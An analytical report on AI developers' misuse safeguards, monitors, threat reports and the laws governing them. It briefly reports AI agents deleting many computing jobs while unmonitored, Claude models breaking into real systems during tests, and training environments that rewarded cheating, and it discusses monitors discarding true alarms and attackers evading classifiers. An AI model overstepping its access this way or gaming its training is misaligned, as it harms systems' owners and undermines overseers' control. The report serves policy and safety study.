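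Developers can also plant known examples and see how many their systems catch. Anthropic did this with the two-stage monitors that check its staff's use of Claude for misaligned behaviour. According to thezvi, the second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also discarded most of the correct alarms. Similar two-stage systems guard against misuse, so a low number of false alarms is reassuring only if the developer also publishes how many real cases its system discarded.

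Published investigations can't fill this gap, because the developers choose which cases to describe. On the day Anthropic published its September report, it said it had disrupted every operation described there, as quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). The report could not include operations that Anthropic never discovered. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that the company was planning to go public that autumn, which gave it another reason to present itself as in control.

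Anthropic's 30-day search for research linked to hostile states was more informative than a collection of striking cases, because it at least covered a defined period. If developers repeatedly searched random samples of all their traffic for misuse, they could estimate how common each kind was and whether it was becoming rarer.

### The clock often starts late

Safeguards may detect misuse too late, so it matters how long the misuse lasted. Developers rarely publish this, and Anthropic didn't for GTG-1002.

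Anthropic acted quickly once it learned about the contractors' stolen access, containing it within 90 minutes, but by then the route had been open to an attacker for several weeks. The response time alone gives a much better impression of the safeguards than the two figures together.

Some problems were noticed only because of the damage they caused. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the document, describes how AI agents working for an Anthropic employee deleted a large number of computing jobs. Nobody was monitoring the agents, and staff noticed them because of the deletions. The agents probably deleted the jobs by mistake, but a malicious person who caused less obvious damage could exploit the same lack of monitoring for much longer.

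Keeping records of requests for longer seems to help. ai.rud.is also reports that Anthropic had seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. This supports the company's case for storing data, though it doesn't show how many such attacks Anthropic missed.

### Three companies, different measures

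The three developers' figures are difficult to compare. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed, while OpenAI has counted the networks it disrupted. One person's network of fake accounts would therefore add many bans to Anthropic's total but only one network to OpenAI's. OpenAI has also published error rates for its biological monitor. Google has described groups and malware, and tested its probes on its own collection of prompts.

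The time AISI needs to find a jailbreak is closer to a common measure, because one organisation can test several companies' models. But it measures only resistance to attack, not false alarms, the speed of detection or whether banned users return.

The most important question is how much the safeguards reduce harm. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), investigators try to answer a related question, how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it, by looking at the speed, scale and depth of each operation. This is the right comparison, but investigators can observe only the attack with AI and have to estimate what would have happened without it.

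Anthropic has tested its defences against distillation more directly, by training other models on Claude's transcripts and measuring how much they learned. This is more informative than counting blocked transcripts because it measures what an attacker would gain. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts an attempt as successful only if the copier obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model improves on high-risk tasks. The defences replace Claude's reasoning and some of the text between its actions with shorter summaries. They clearly reduced the improvement in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic admits that the defences are not yet very robust against people who try to get around them.

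### Moving to another model

Even a safeguard that works may just lead people to use another model. A user whom Claude refuses can try ChatGPT or Gemini, or download an open-weight model and run it on a computer where no developer can read their requests or cut off their access.

The investigators' own cases support this objection. The dating-app fraud used models from three developers, and the platform that served life scientists sent some prompts to one of Claude's competitors. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, writes that the user behind the virus proposal turned to less restricted models after a refusal, using software that disguised their location. These cases show that users can switch models, but not how many blocked users do, because a developer usually loses sight of those who leave.

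The objection is strongest for tasks that almost any model can do. Someone who wants short political comments or simple phishing emails doesn't need the best model, so a ban does little more than make them switch to another. The objection is weaker for difficult work, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software, where a less capable model may fail.

How much the safeguards protect people depends on how far freely available models lag behind the closed ones. The commentator at ai.rud.is thinks GLM 5.3, an open-weight model anyone can use, is as capable as Mythos 5. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested a different open-weight model, Kimi K3, and their preliminary finding was that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. Their joint test deserves more weight than one person's opinion, but it doesn't show how capable GLM 5.3 is. Any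 gap protects people only until an open-weight model can do the same work, because attackers then no longer have to defeat the safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT.

That still leaves defenders time to prepare. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. The Next Web reports that the project found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. The figure comes from Anthropic's own project and counts flaws found, not fixed. Still, if an equally capable open-weight model arrived, say, six months later, attackers using it would find fewer easy targets. Delay probably helps less in biology, because a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

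Switching also causes problems for the attacker. Software built around one model may work badly with another, and the replacement may make more mistakes. Running a large open-weight model requires expensive computers, and renting them creates new payment records. An attacker who moves to another developer's service has to open accounts there, which investigators can sometimes connect with the old ones, as OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the people in Kenya shows. Switching can also take time, which may be why A2Z's accounts went quiet for more than two months after OpenAI's ban.

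Anthropic has also tried to avoid driving suspicious users away completely. Leong reports that it limited some of their accounts to older, less capable models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. These users get less help, and Anthropic can presumably still see what they ask. This makes sense only if the older models are safe enough. Anthropic says that in 2025 its models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give this assurance for its newest models.

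Instead of using a weaker model, the most capable attackers could try to steal a stronger one. As ai.rud.is points out, stricter identity checks, limits on zero data retention and defences against copying all make theft more attractive. Anthropic's current security standard doesn't aim to stop state hackers who use a series of previously unknown flaws, and the company says no leading developer can reliably stop them. Stronger safeguards on the public service may therefore lead some of these attackers to concentrate on Anthropic's own servers.

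## What laws and company rules required, and when

Anthropic broke its own promise when it failed to run its biological classifiers on its contractors' conversations. No American statute penalised a developer for breaking such a promise until January 2026, more than seven months after the failure began. To test whether compliance explains the growth of safeguards, it helps to check whether each rule was in force, or clearly coming, when a safeguard appeared, and whether the rule's text requires anything like that safeguard.

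A statute binds every company it covers, and a regulator or court can fine those that break it. A developer's own framework binds only that developer, which can change it. A voluntary pledge to a government, such as the White House commitments of 2023, usually carries no penalty. These distinctions have become less clear, because California now fines companies that break their own frameworks, and the European Union lets companies meet binding duties by following a voluntary code.

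Four laws matter most. None of them expressly requires a developer to run classifiers, ban users or publish threat reports.

| Law | In force | Main duties that bear on misuse | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Reduce the gravest risks, monitor the model in use, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
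| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

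### Europe comes closest to requiring a filter

The AI Act places special duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it.

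The Code's text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires safety measures that are "appropriate" and robust enough to withstand jailbreaks. Its examples include filtering requests and answers, training a model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users, but a developer may choose other measures. In practice, a company that offers a dangerous model to the public would struggle to satisfy the Code without a classifier, because Anthropic's tests had shown that refusal training alone did little against determined attackers.

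Signatories to the Code must also monitor a model after its release to check whether its risks are still acceptable. The suggested methods include collecting information about breaches of the usage rules, and watching known malware and public forums. Threat-intelligence teams do similar work for a different purpose, and a developer could meet this requirement without closing the accounts of users who broke the rules.

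The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has stricter rules on incidents. Once a developer learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the EU's AI Office, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. Anthropic detected espionage by a group it calls GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and published its account in mid-November. If any of the intrusions counted as a serious breach under the Code, Anthropic would have had to report it to the AI Office within five days, but would not have had to tell the public. The Code asks for public summaries of safety frameworks and model reports only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets developers leave out sensitive details.

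The Code could still affect classifiers indirectly. Under its opening principles, appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art". In early 2026, Anthropic and Google showed that probes could screen traffic at a small fraction of the earlier cost, which made it harder for competitors to argue that screening was too expensive. Once one company adopts a measure voluntarily, regulators can therefore come to expect it of the others. This makes it hard to tell whether any new safeguard in Europe is voluntary from August 2026, when enforcement began.

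CSET considers the chapter's minimum standard far beyond current industry practice. That is probably true of the requirements to give outside evaluators access to versions of a model with the fewest safeguards and to keep incident records for at least five years. It is less true of measures against misuse, since Anthropic was already running classifiers on Claude Opus 4 by the time the Code appeared, and OpenAI had been publishing threat reports for more than a year.

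### California makes companies follow their own rules

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed its successor on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly said the new bill took a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

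The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework that explains how they identify dangerous abilities, what protections they apply and how they respond to incidents. With each new model, they must also publish its intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a summary of the risk assessments. The law doesn't specify which uses to forbid or how to enforce the restrictions.

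California law requires developers to follow their own written frameworks, and those that don't can be fined. If a framework promises a classifier, the state in effect requires one, but it has much less to enforce when the framework promises only "appropriate mitigations".

The law also covers only catastrophes. These are single incidents in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a biological or similar weapon, escaped control, or committed an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Few of the cases that investigators have published come near this threshold:

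- If all 17 organisations that GTG-2002 attacked had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the amount in the law.
- GTG-1002's operators made four to six key decisions in each attack, which a court might well regard as meaningful oversight.
- The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people and injured 27, still fewer than the law's 50, and ChatGPT did none of the things on its list.

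Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's narrow definition, so a user's threat to commit a shooting may not trigger it. Anthropic was following its own policy when it reported the woman in Florida to the police.

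Under SB 53, giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. The contractors were rating Claude's answers to help train it, so the duties that apply at deployment probably did not cover their conversations. The law's ban on misleading statements is more relevant, because Anthropic mistakenly claimed in February 2026 that it vetted users exempt from its classifiers. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic says it had not considered the platforms these contractors used, which supports good faith but doesn't settle whether the mistake was reasonable.

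Even a clear violation of California's SB 53 would cost a large developer little. The maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.01% of yearly revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, while the European maximum for the same developer would be 3%, or $300 million. An earlier version of SB 53 set the limit at $10 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Late amendments also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, so a developer has less to report if it stops an attack before any harm occurs.

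### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and a softer amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*) and adopted California's revenue threshold. A new permanent office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law (Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*) and could build up expertise in checking developers' claims.

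Illinois followed with its own AI safety law in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the deadline for reporting critical incidents as 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The duties in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* otherwise follow California's pattern of frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries.

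Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers' compliance, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An auditor could ask Anthropic to prove that its classifiers run on every route to its models, a check that would have exposed the contractors' gap. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says this duty and the duty to have a framework begin in January 2028. The same firm thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all of them. That standard covers documents and incident reports much more than the daily work of stopping misuse.

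The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute in early December 2026. The administration had instead tried to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these actions was a statute.

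The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would require risk frameworks, model cards, independent audits and incident reports. Its original text would also have stopped states from adding duties in several of these areas.

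The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, which changed the bill's prospects. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of her version, which would leave stricter state laws in force, though she had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require developers to disclose how they use AI to build new AI.

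More states may act in the meantime. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, describes his plan to make companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. These are again the duties California chose.

### The dates side by side

The next table sets some of the main safeguards and reports beside the rule that could have compelled them.

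| Date | Safeguard or report | Rule that could have compelled it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 | OpenAI's free moderation classifier | None |
| February 2024 | OpenAI's and Microsoft's reports on state hackers | None; the 2023 pledges covered sharing information, not publishing it |
| May 2025 | Biological classifiers on Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's own policy; the EU duties began in August |
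| July 2025 | Biological monitor for ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's own framework; the EU duties began about two weeks later |
| November 2025 | Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 | None for publication; the EU Code may have required a confidential report |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's more flexible criteria for telling the police | None; Canada introduced its bill in June |
| June 2026 | Wider classifiers and 30-day data storage for Fable | EU duties, not yet enforceable, could cover the classifiers; no rule set the storage period |
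| September 2026 | Stronger cyber safeguards for Astra | OpenAI's own framework, and EU duties that were enforceable by then |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's report on weapons, surveillance and distillation | None |
| November 2026 | Public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | EU monitoring duties could cover the purpose; no rule required this design |

Moderation classifiers, threat reports and biological classifiers all existed before any of the four laws could have required them, which suggests that companies did not introduce them simply to comply. The evidence is weaker for the biological classifiers, because the AI Act had been law since August 2024 and experts were already drafting the Code when Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. A company that planned to sell its models in Europe had good reason to expect that it would soon need some kind of protection.

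Companies' expectation of a law can't explain the threat reports in the same way, because the four laws still don't require them nearly three years after OpenAI published its first. The laws also let developers decide whether to ban an account, hear an appeal, name the state behind an operation, warn a competitor or give defenders indicators of compromise. Much of this work concerns ordinary crime, such as dating fraud, which these laws on catastrophic and systemic risk mostly don't cover.

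Older laws do require some operational work. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know about it, but not to search for it. This law therefore partly explains Anthropic's reports of such material, though it didn't require the matching and classifiers that found most of it. Victims' lawsuits also put pressure on companies without relying on any rule that mentions classifiers. OpenAI is defending itself against general claims such as negligence over Tumbler Ridge, and a large damages award could easily exceed every fine in SB 53.

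### Promises that their authors can change

The developers' own frameworks explain the 2025 classifiers much better than statutes do. The companies introduced the classifiers with the first models that might have crossed the frameworks' thresholds. In line with their promises, Anthropic and OpenAI built their strongest filters for biological weapons and left other harmful answers much easier to obtain.

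Concern about harm could also explain that pattern, though it explains the timing less well. Biological weapons could kill far more people than fraud or phishing, so a company that simply cared about preventing harm would probably have started with them too. But Anthropic switched on its protections for a particular release because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold. Without a written threshold, staff who wanted more time for safety would have had to win that argument again for each model, against colleagues with a launch date to meet.

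The weakness of such a rule is that the company it restrains can also rewrite it. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before it released ChatGPT agent. The revision contains a clause for the case that a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, but it promises to take these steps:

1. It will confirm that the risks in the world have really changed.
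2. It will acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
3. It will assess whether the adjustment meaningfully increases the overall risk of severe harm, and go ahead only if it doesn't.
4. It will keep its safeguards at a more protective level than the rival's.

If a competitor released a model that could help novices make biological weapons, with no filter, OpenAI could argue that its own two-stage monitor now prevented little harm, since attackers would use the other model, and replace it with a cheaper filter. The cheaper filter would easily meet the fourth condition, because any filter is more protective than none. The third condition is the real restraint, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met it. The argument has some basis, since the harm a safeguard prevents does depend on what else attackers can use. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the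 standard for all of them.

The same revision removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks. OpenAI said it would address that risk through its rules for the model, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. This moved part of the work from a rule that could delay a release to teams that act once the model is in use. The investigators gained more responsibility but no power to delay a launch. Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The EU Code had listed the same risk two months earlier, so compliance may have played a part in Google's decision.

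Anthropic has also changed its promises. It narrowed its security standard just before releasing Claude Opus 4, and made a much larger change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version weakened the 2023 pledge to pause development. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, which is when a pause would most hurt its competitive position.

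Version 3.0 dropped the pause pledge, Anthropic's firmest commitment, but it also committed the company to more openness about its failures by introducing the Risk Reports, one of which later disclosed the 133 million unfiltered exchanges. The safeguards did not weaken immediately. Anthropic widened its classifiers when it released Fable in June, so the pledge was evidently not the only reason it maintained its safeguards. Nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do under version 3.0 if it could not make a model safe enough and a rival was about to release a similar one.

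SB 53 may encourage developers to drop ambitious promises from their frameworks. A developer can be fined for breaking such a promise, but to delete it, the developer only has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's new policy, which dropped a pledge, took effect less than eight weeks after the law did. The timing is weak evidence that the law influenced Anthropic, since competition was reason enough to drop the pledge, but the incentive applies to every company the law covers.

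### Acting early to shape the law

A company that adopted safeguards before any law required them may have hoped to persuade legislators that no law was needed, or to influence what a law would contain.

The text of SB 53 supports the second possibility. The legislature noted that major developers had "already voluntarily established" publishing safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and then made it compulsory. The law also lets developers meet the reporting duty through the system cards they were already publishing. For companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, it mostly required documents they already knew how to write. Without an industry practice to copy, the legislature might have demanded something more expensive, as SB 1047 had.

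Companies also pressed lawmakers directly during drafting. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final text reduced developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry. Still, influence over a law doesn't prove that a company adopted its safeguards to gain that influence. Legislators often copy existing practice because they know it is feasible.

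The argument that companies adopted safeguards to impress legislators is most convincing for inexpensive, visible measures, such as a published framework that company representatives can show a committee. It is less convincing for Anthropic's first classifiers, which used a lot of computing power and sometimes annoyed paying scientists, because a policy document would probably have satisfied legislators. It is also less convincing for probes that use less computing power and for reviews of whole accounts, since legislators can hardly see either.

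Threat reports are inexpensive and visible, but they also give legislators reasons to intervene. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 led to a request that the company testify before Congress, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want the new Congress to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would have taken a considerable risk by announcing that spies had used its model to break into other organisations.

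Publishing early lets developers decide what a threat report looks like, including how much evidence it contains. If legislators later make such reports compulsory, they may copy this format, just as California copied the frameworks. A law written for outside readers would more likely require the dates when misuse began and was detected, the number of similar cases, and enough technical evidence for others to check the account.

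## Staff, money and standing beside alignment research

None of the laws discussed so far specifies how many investigators a developer must employ, what it must pay them or whether they can delay a launch. Developers decide these things themselves, so their choices should reveal more about the standing of operational safety work than compliance documents do. They publish only some of these choices, and Anthropic's job advertisements are among the few sources with exact figures.

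### What an investigator earns

The salaries below come from four advertisements: Anthropic's *Technical Threat Investigator*, *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards*, *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator* and *Threat Intelligence Engineer* (2026).

| Job at Anthropic | Advertisement | Yearly salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat investigator | February 2025 | $180,000–315,000 |
| Threat investigator, mainly for influence operations | September 2025 | $230,000–355,000 |
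| Cyber threat investigator | June 2026 | $230,000–290,000 |
| Threat intelligence engineer | July 2026 | $300,000 |

The lowest advertised salary for an investigator rose by $50,000 in about seven months. The job board that carried the July advertisement lists a median salary of $192,000 for software engineers, based on 1,848 salaries, so Anthropic evidently doesn't treat investigation as low-paid support work. A comparison with Anthropic's alignment researchers would be more useful, but these advertisements don't cover them. They also leave out shares, which could be worth a lot because Anthropic is planning to go public.

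The jobs have become more specialised. In 2023, Anthropic advertised for a general investigator. By 2026 it had one job for investigating hacking and another, *Technical Scaled Abuse Threat Investigator*, for distillation, account abuse, fraud and scams. Companies usually divide work this way once they have enough to keep specialists busy, but the advertisements don't show how many people Anthropic hired.

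Good pay may also compensate for an unpleasant job. Anthropic warned applicants in September 2025 that they might see sexual, violent or disturbing material and have to respond to emergencies on weekends and holidays. Dave Willner cited the job's demands on his family life when he left OpenAI in 2023. Investigators can also work for banks, governments and security companies, so Anthropic may have to pay them well whether or not it values their work highly.

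### Rank, release decisions and computing power

Anthropic describes its Safeguards team as specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, but gives no headcount for the team or for its threat investigators. It also doesn't say in either description who the team's leaders report to. Without headcounts, outsiders can't tell whether safeguards staff have grown faster than the company as a whole.

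Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* formally ranks misuse work equally with alignment research. It lists Safeguards as a priority beside Security, Alignment and Policy, and treats many of its goals as tasks for the whole company. A formal listing is weak evidence of equal standing in practice. At Google, the best-known investigators belong to Google Threat Intelligence Group, whose expertise the company also sells to cloud customers, while Shah and colleagues wrote their safety plan at Google DeepMind. The investigators may therefore have a more secure budget than the alignment researchers, but less influence on how Google trains its models.

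Power over releases is harder to assess. An internal advisory group at OpenAI judged the safeguards for ChatGPT agent sufficient, and Anthropic's safeguards staff added protections to the computer-use tool before its launch. These people clearly influenced what the companies released, but neither company has said that safeguards staff stopped a launch the product side wanted in either case. Without a visible disagreement, outsiders cannot tell whether such staff can overrule the leadership or whether the leadership has simply agreed with their advice.

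Computing power is a more concrete measure of what a company will spend on safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens. If the ones in use in 2025 were anything like the research version, which added about 24% to Claude's computation, Anthropic accepted a substantial expense to keep a small number of dangerous answers from users. The more efficient designs of early 2026 removed most of that extra computation. That was good engineering, but it also means the classifiers' computing use is no longer much evidence of how large an expense Anthropic would accept.

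### 150 engineers for a few months

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The transfer was part of a push that had begun in early April, so it was not a response to the company's admission, a month before the announcement, that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The security team had concluded that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Mythos was now worth stealing and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that existing monitoring couldn't handle.

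Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If each engineer spent ten weeks on the effort, the total would be almost 29 person-years. Delaying the features may have cost Anthropic more than the engineers' salaries.

This was a real sacrifice, but most of it went toward protecting Anthropic itself. The company reduced the number of accounts with access to its models and customers' data, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and made internal services verify each other's identity. These measures make it harder for a thief to break in or an AI agent to escape, but they do little to stop a paying customer from using Claude to write malware.

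Anthropic also says in the announcement that some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning, two stages of building a model, to work on safeguards and security. It doesn't say how many moved or how they divided their time between safeguards and security.

The security team could also put its work ahead of other work, including research. Such authority would show high standing, but Anthropic attributes it to the security team, not to the people who investigate misuse.

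Alignment problems also stopped work in the same month. Anthropic had found that some of its *training environments*, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, rewarded cheating. It froze changes to the environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them and restored those only after fixing them. Both security and alignment could therefore interrupt work on new models and products in the spring of 2026, but Anthropic has published no comparable example that began with its threat investigators.

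### Counting papers

Research papers bring a field recognition, and outsiders can count them. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, did this for five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They worked as follows:

1. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used OpenAlex, a research database, and added material from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.
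2. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "risk" and "robustness", then had an OpenAI model check which papers really concerned safety or reliability. This left 1,178, of which 383 came from companies.
3. A model assigned each paper to exactly one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, or risks after deployment.
4. They divided the credit for joint papers. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half an OpenAI paper.

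One study found that companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, most of which takes place before a model is in use. Only 4% of their papers dealt with what the study calls high-risk areas, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

That 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those that have nothing to do with safety. The universities' share was only 6%. Most of the areas concern harm from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice. The area closest to misuse covers spam, phishing and false information, and has eight papers from companies and 53 from universities.

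Strauss and colleagues also found only four papers on moderation and filtering. Judging by their titles, two are about Google's advertisements, one is about open-source software projects and one is about toxic content. None seems to be about screening what people ask a chatbot. The count is too low, because it leaves out OpenAI's 2022 paper on the moderation classifier and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* from January 2025, both published within the study's period.

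The study also can't give a single figure for research on misuse, because its categories split that research up. Alignment includes making models "harmless", so a paper on teaching a model to refuse criminals would probably count as alignment. Work on jailbreaks belongs under privacy and security, while phishing and ransomware appear under risks after deployment. The study is also inconsistent about which OpenAI model sorted the papers.

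A larger limitation is that people who do operational work seldom write papers about it. An investigator who bans a network of accounts may write a threat report, and an engineer who retrains a classifier may write nothing. The study also excludes system cards, where OpenAI published the error rates of its biological monitor. A count of papers can show which work earned academic recognition, which until March 2025 was mostly alignment and testing, but not what the companies spent their money on.

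Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. The commercial one is that a company has little reason to publish research on the harm its own product causes. The ideological one is that much alignment research grew out of concern about human extinction, which directs attention to what a future model might do by itself. Both are plausible, but the study counts papers and doesn't test motives.

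The study ended just as research on safeguards was getting started. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that Anthropic formed a Safeguards Research Team in early 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published the papers on probes and on classifiers that need less compute. In May 2025, Strauss and colleagues could reasonably complain that the misuse Anthropic had documented hadn't led to a proportionate investment in research. That complaint is less convincing now, at least for classifiers. But the recognition has gone mainly to the machine-learning side, and the people who review accounts, trace operators and answer alerts still have few publications.

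### Two departures

Even if alignment research had higher standing, its position was not secure. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

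OpenAI published its first long report on influence operations in the same month. The two kinds of safety work needed different resources, so the timing doesn't show that one replaced the other. Superalignment needed a large share of the company's computing power, its scarcest resource, for research that might not pay off for years. A few investigators with access to chat records could produce a report in days or weeks. Operational work may be easier to keep because it costs less and produces visible results sooner.

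The second to leave was Mrinank Sharma, the lead author of *Constitutional Classifiers*, who had headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since its creation. He announced his resignation on 9 February 2026 in a letter warning of a world "in peril". Heise's *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger* reports that he also mentioned pressure within Anthropic to push aside what really matters. According to NDTV, commentators suggested that compromises on safety might have prompted him to leave.

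Sharma's remark about pressure deserves attention because he was in a position to know, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic neglected his team. The timing can make neglect seem a likely reason for his departure, since Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, which weakened its pledge to pause development, took effect 15 days later. But his letter covered bioweapons and other world crises as well as AI, and he planned to turn to poetry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* notes, with some impatience, that the letter also praised Anthropic at length. He may not have been complaining about how the company treated his team.

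His career also suggests that researchers, at least, can move easily between alignment and misuse work. He wrote in his letter that he had studied why AI models flatter their users, which is usually considered an alignment problem, and had then developed defences against bioterrorism.

### Can a model be safe by itself?

One argument for giving operational work high standing is that some misuse can't be prevented inside the model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology).

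Their main example is a phishing email, which may tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model writes the text without access to it, so it can't distinguish this request from an honest one. A developer could prevent the misuse by making the model refuse to write emails, but nobody would want that model. The same applies to propaganda that relies on true statements in a misleading context, because the propagandist can add the context afterwards.

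Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse must be outside the model. They favour looking for misuse after the fact, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while the model has to decide on each request immediately. The investigator may also be able to see what the user later did with the answers.

Cullen O'Keefe disagreed with part of this in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He argued that some protections make sense in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements for or against any of these are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends. They also didn't regard alignment or red-teaming as useless. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how many such exceptions there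 are.

Detailed instructions for a biological weapon look like another one. Narayanan and Kapoor thought models added little, since the information was already online and the hard part was the laboratory work. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out that their models would add more than that. It makes sense both for the model to refuse such requests and for a classifier to block them, even if this inconveniences some scientists.

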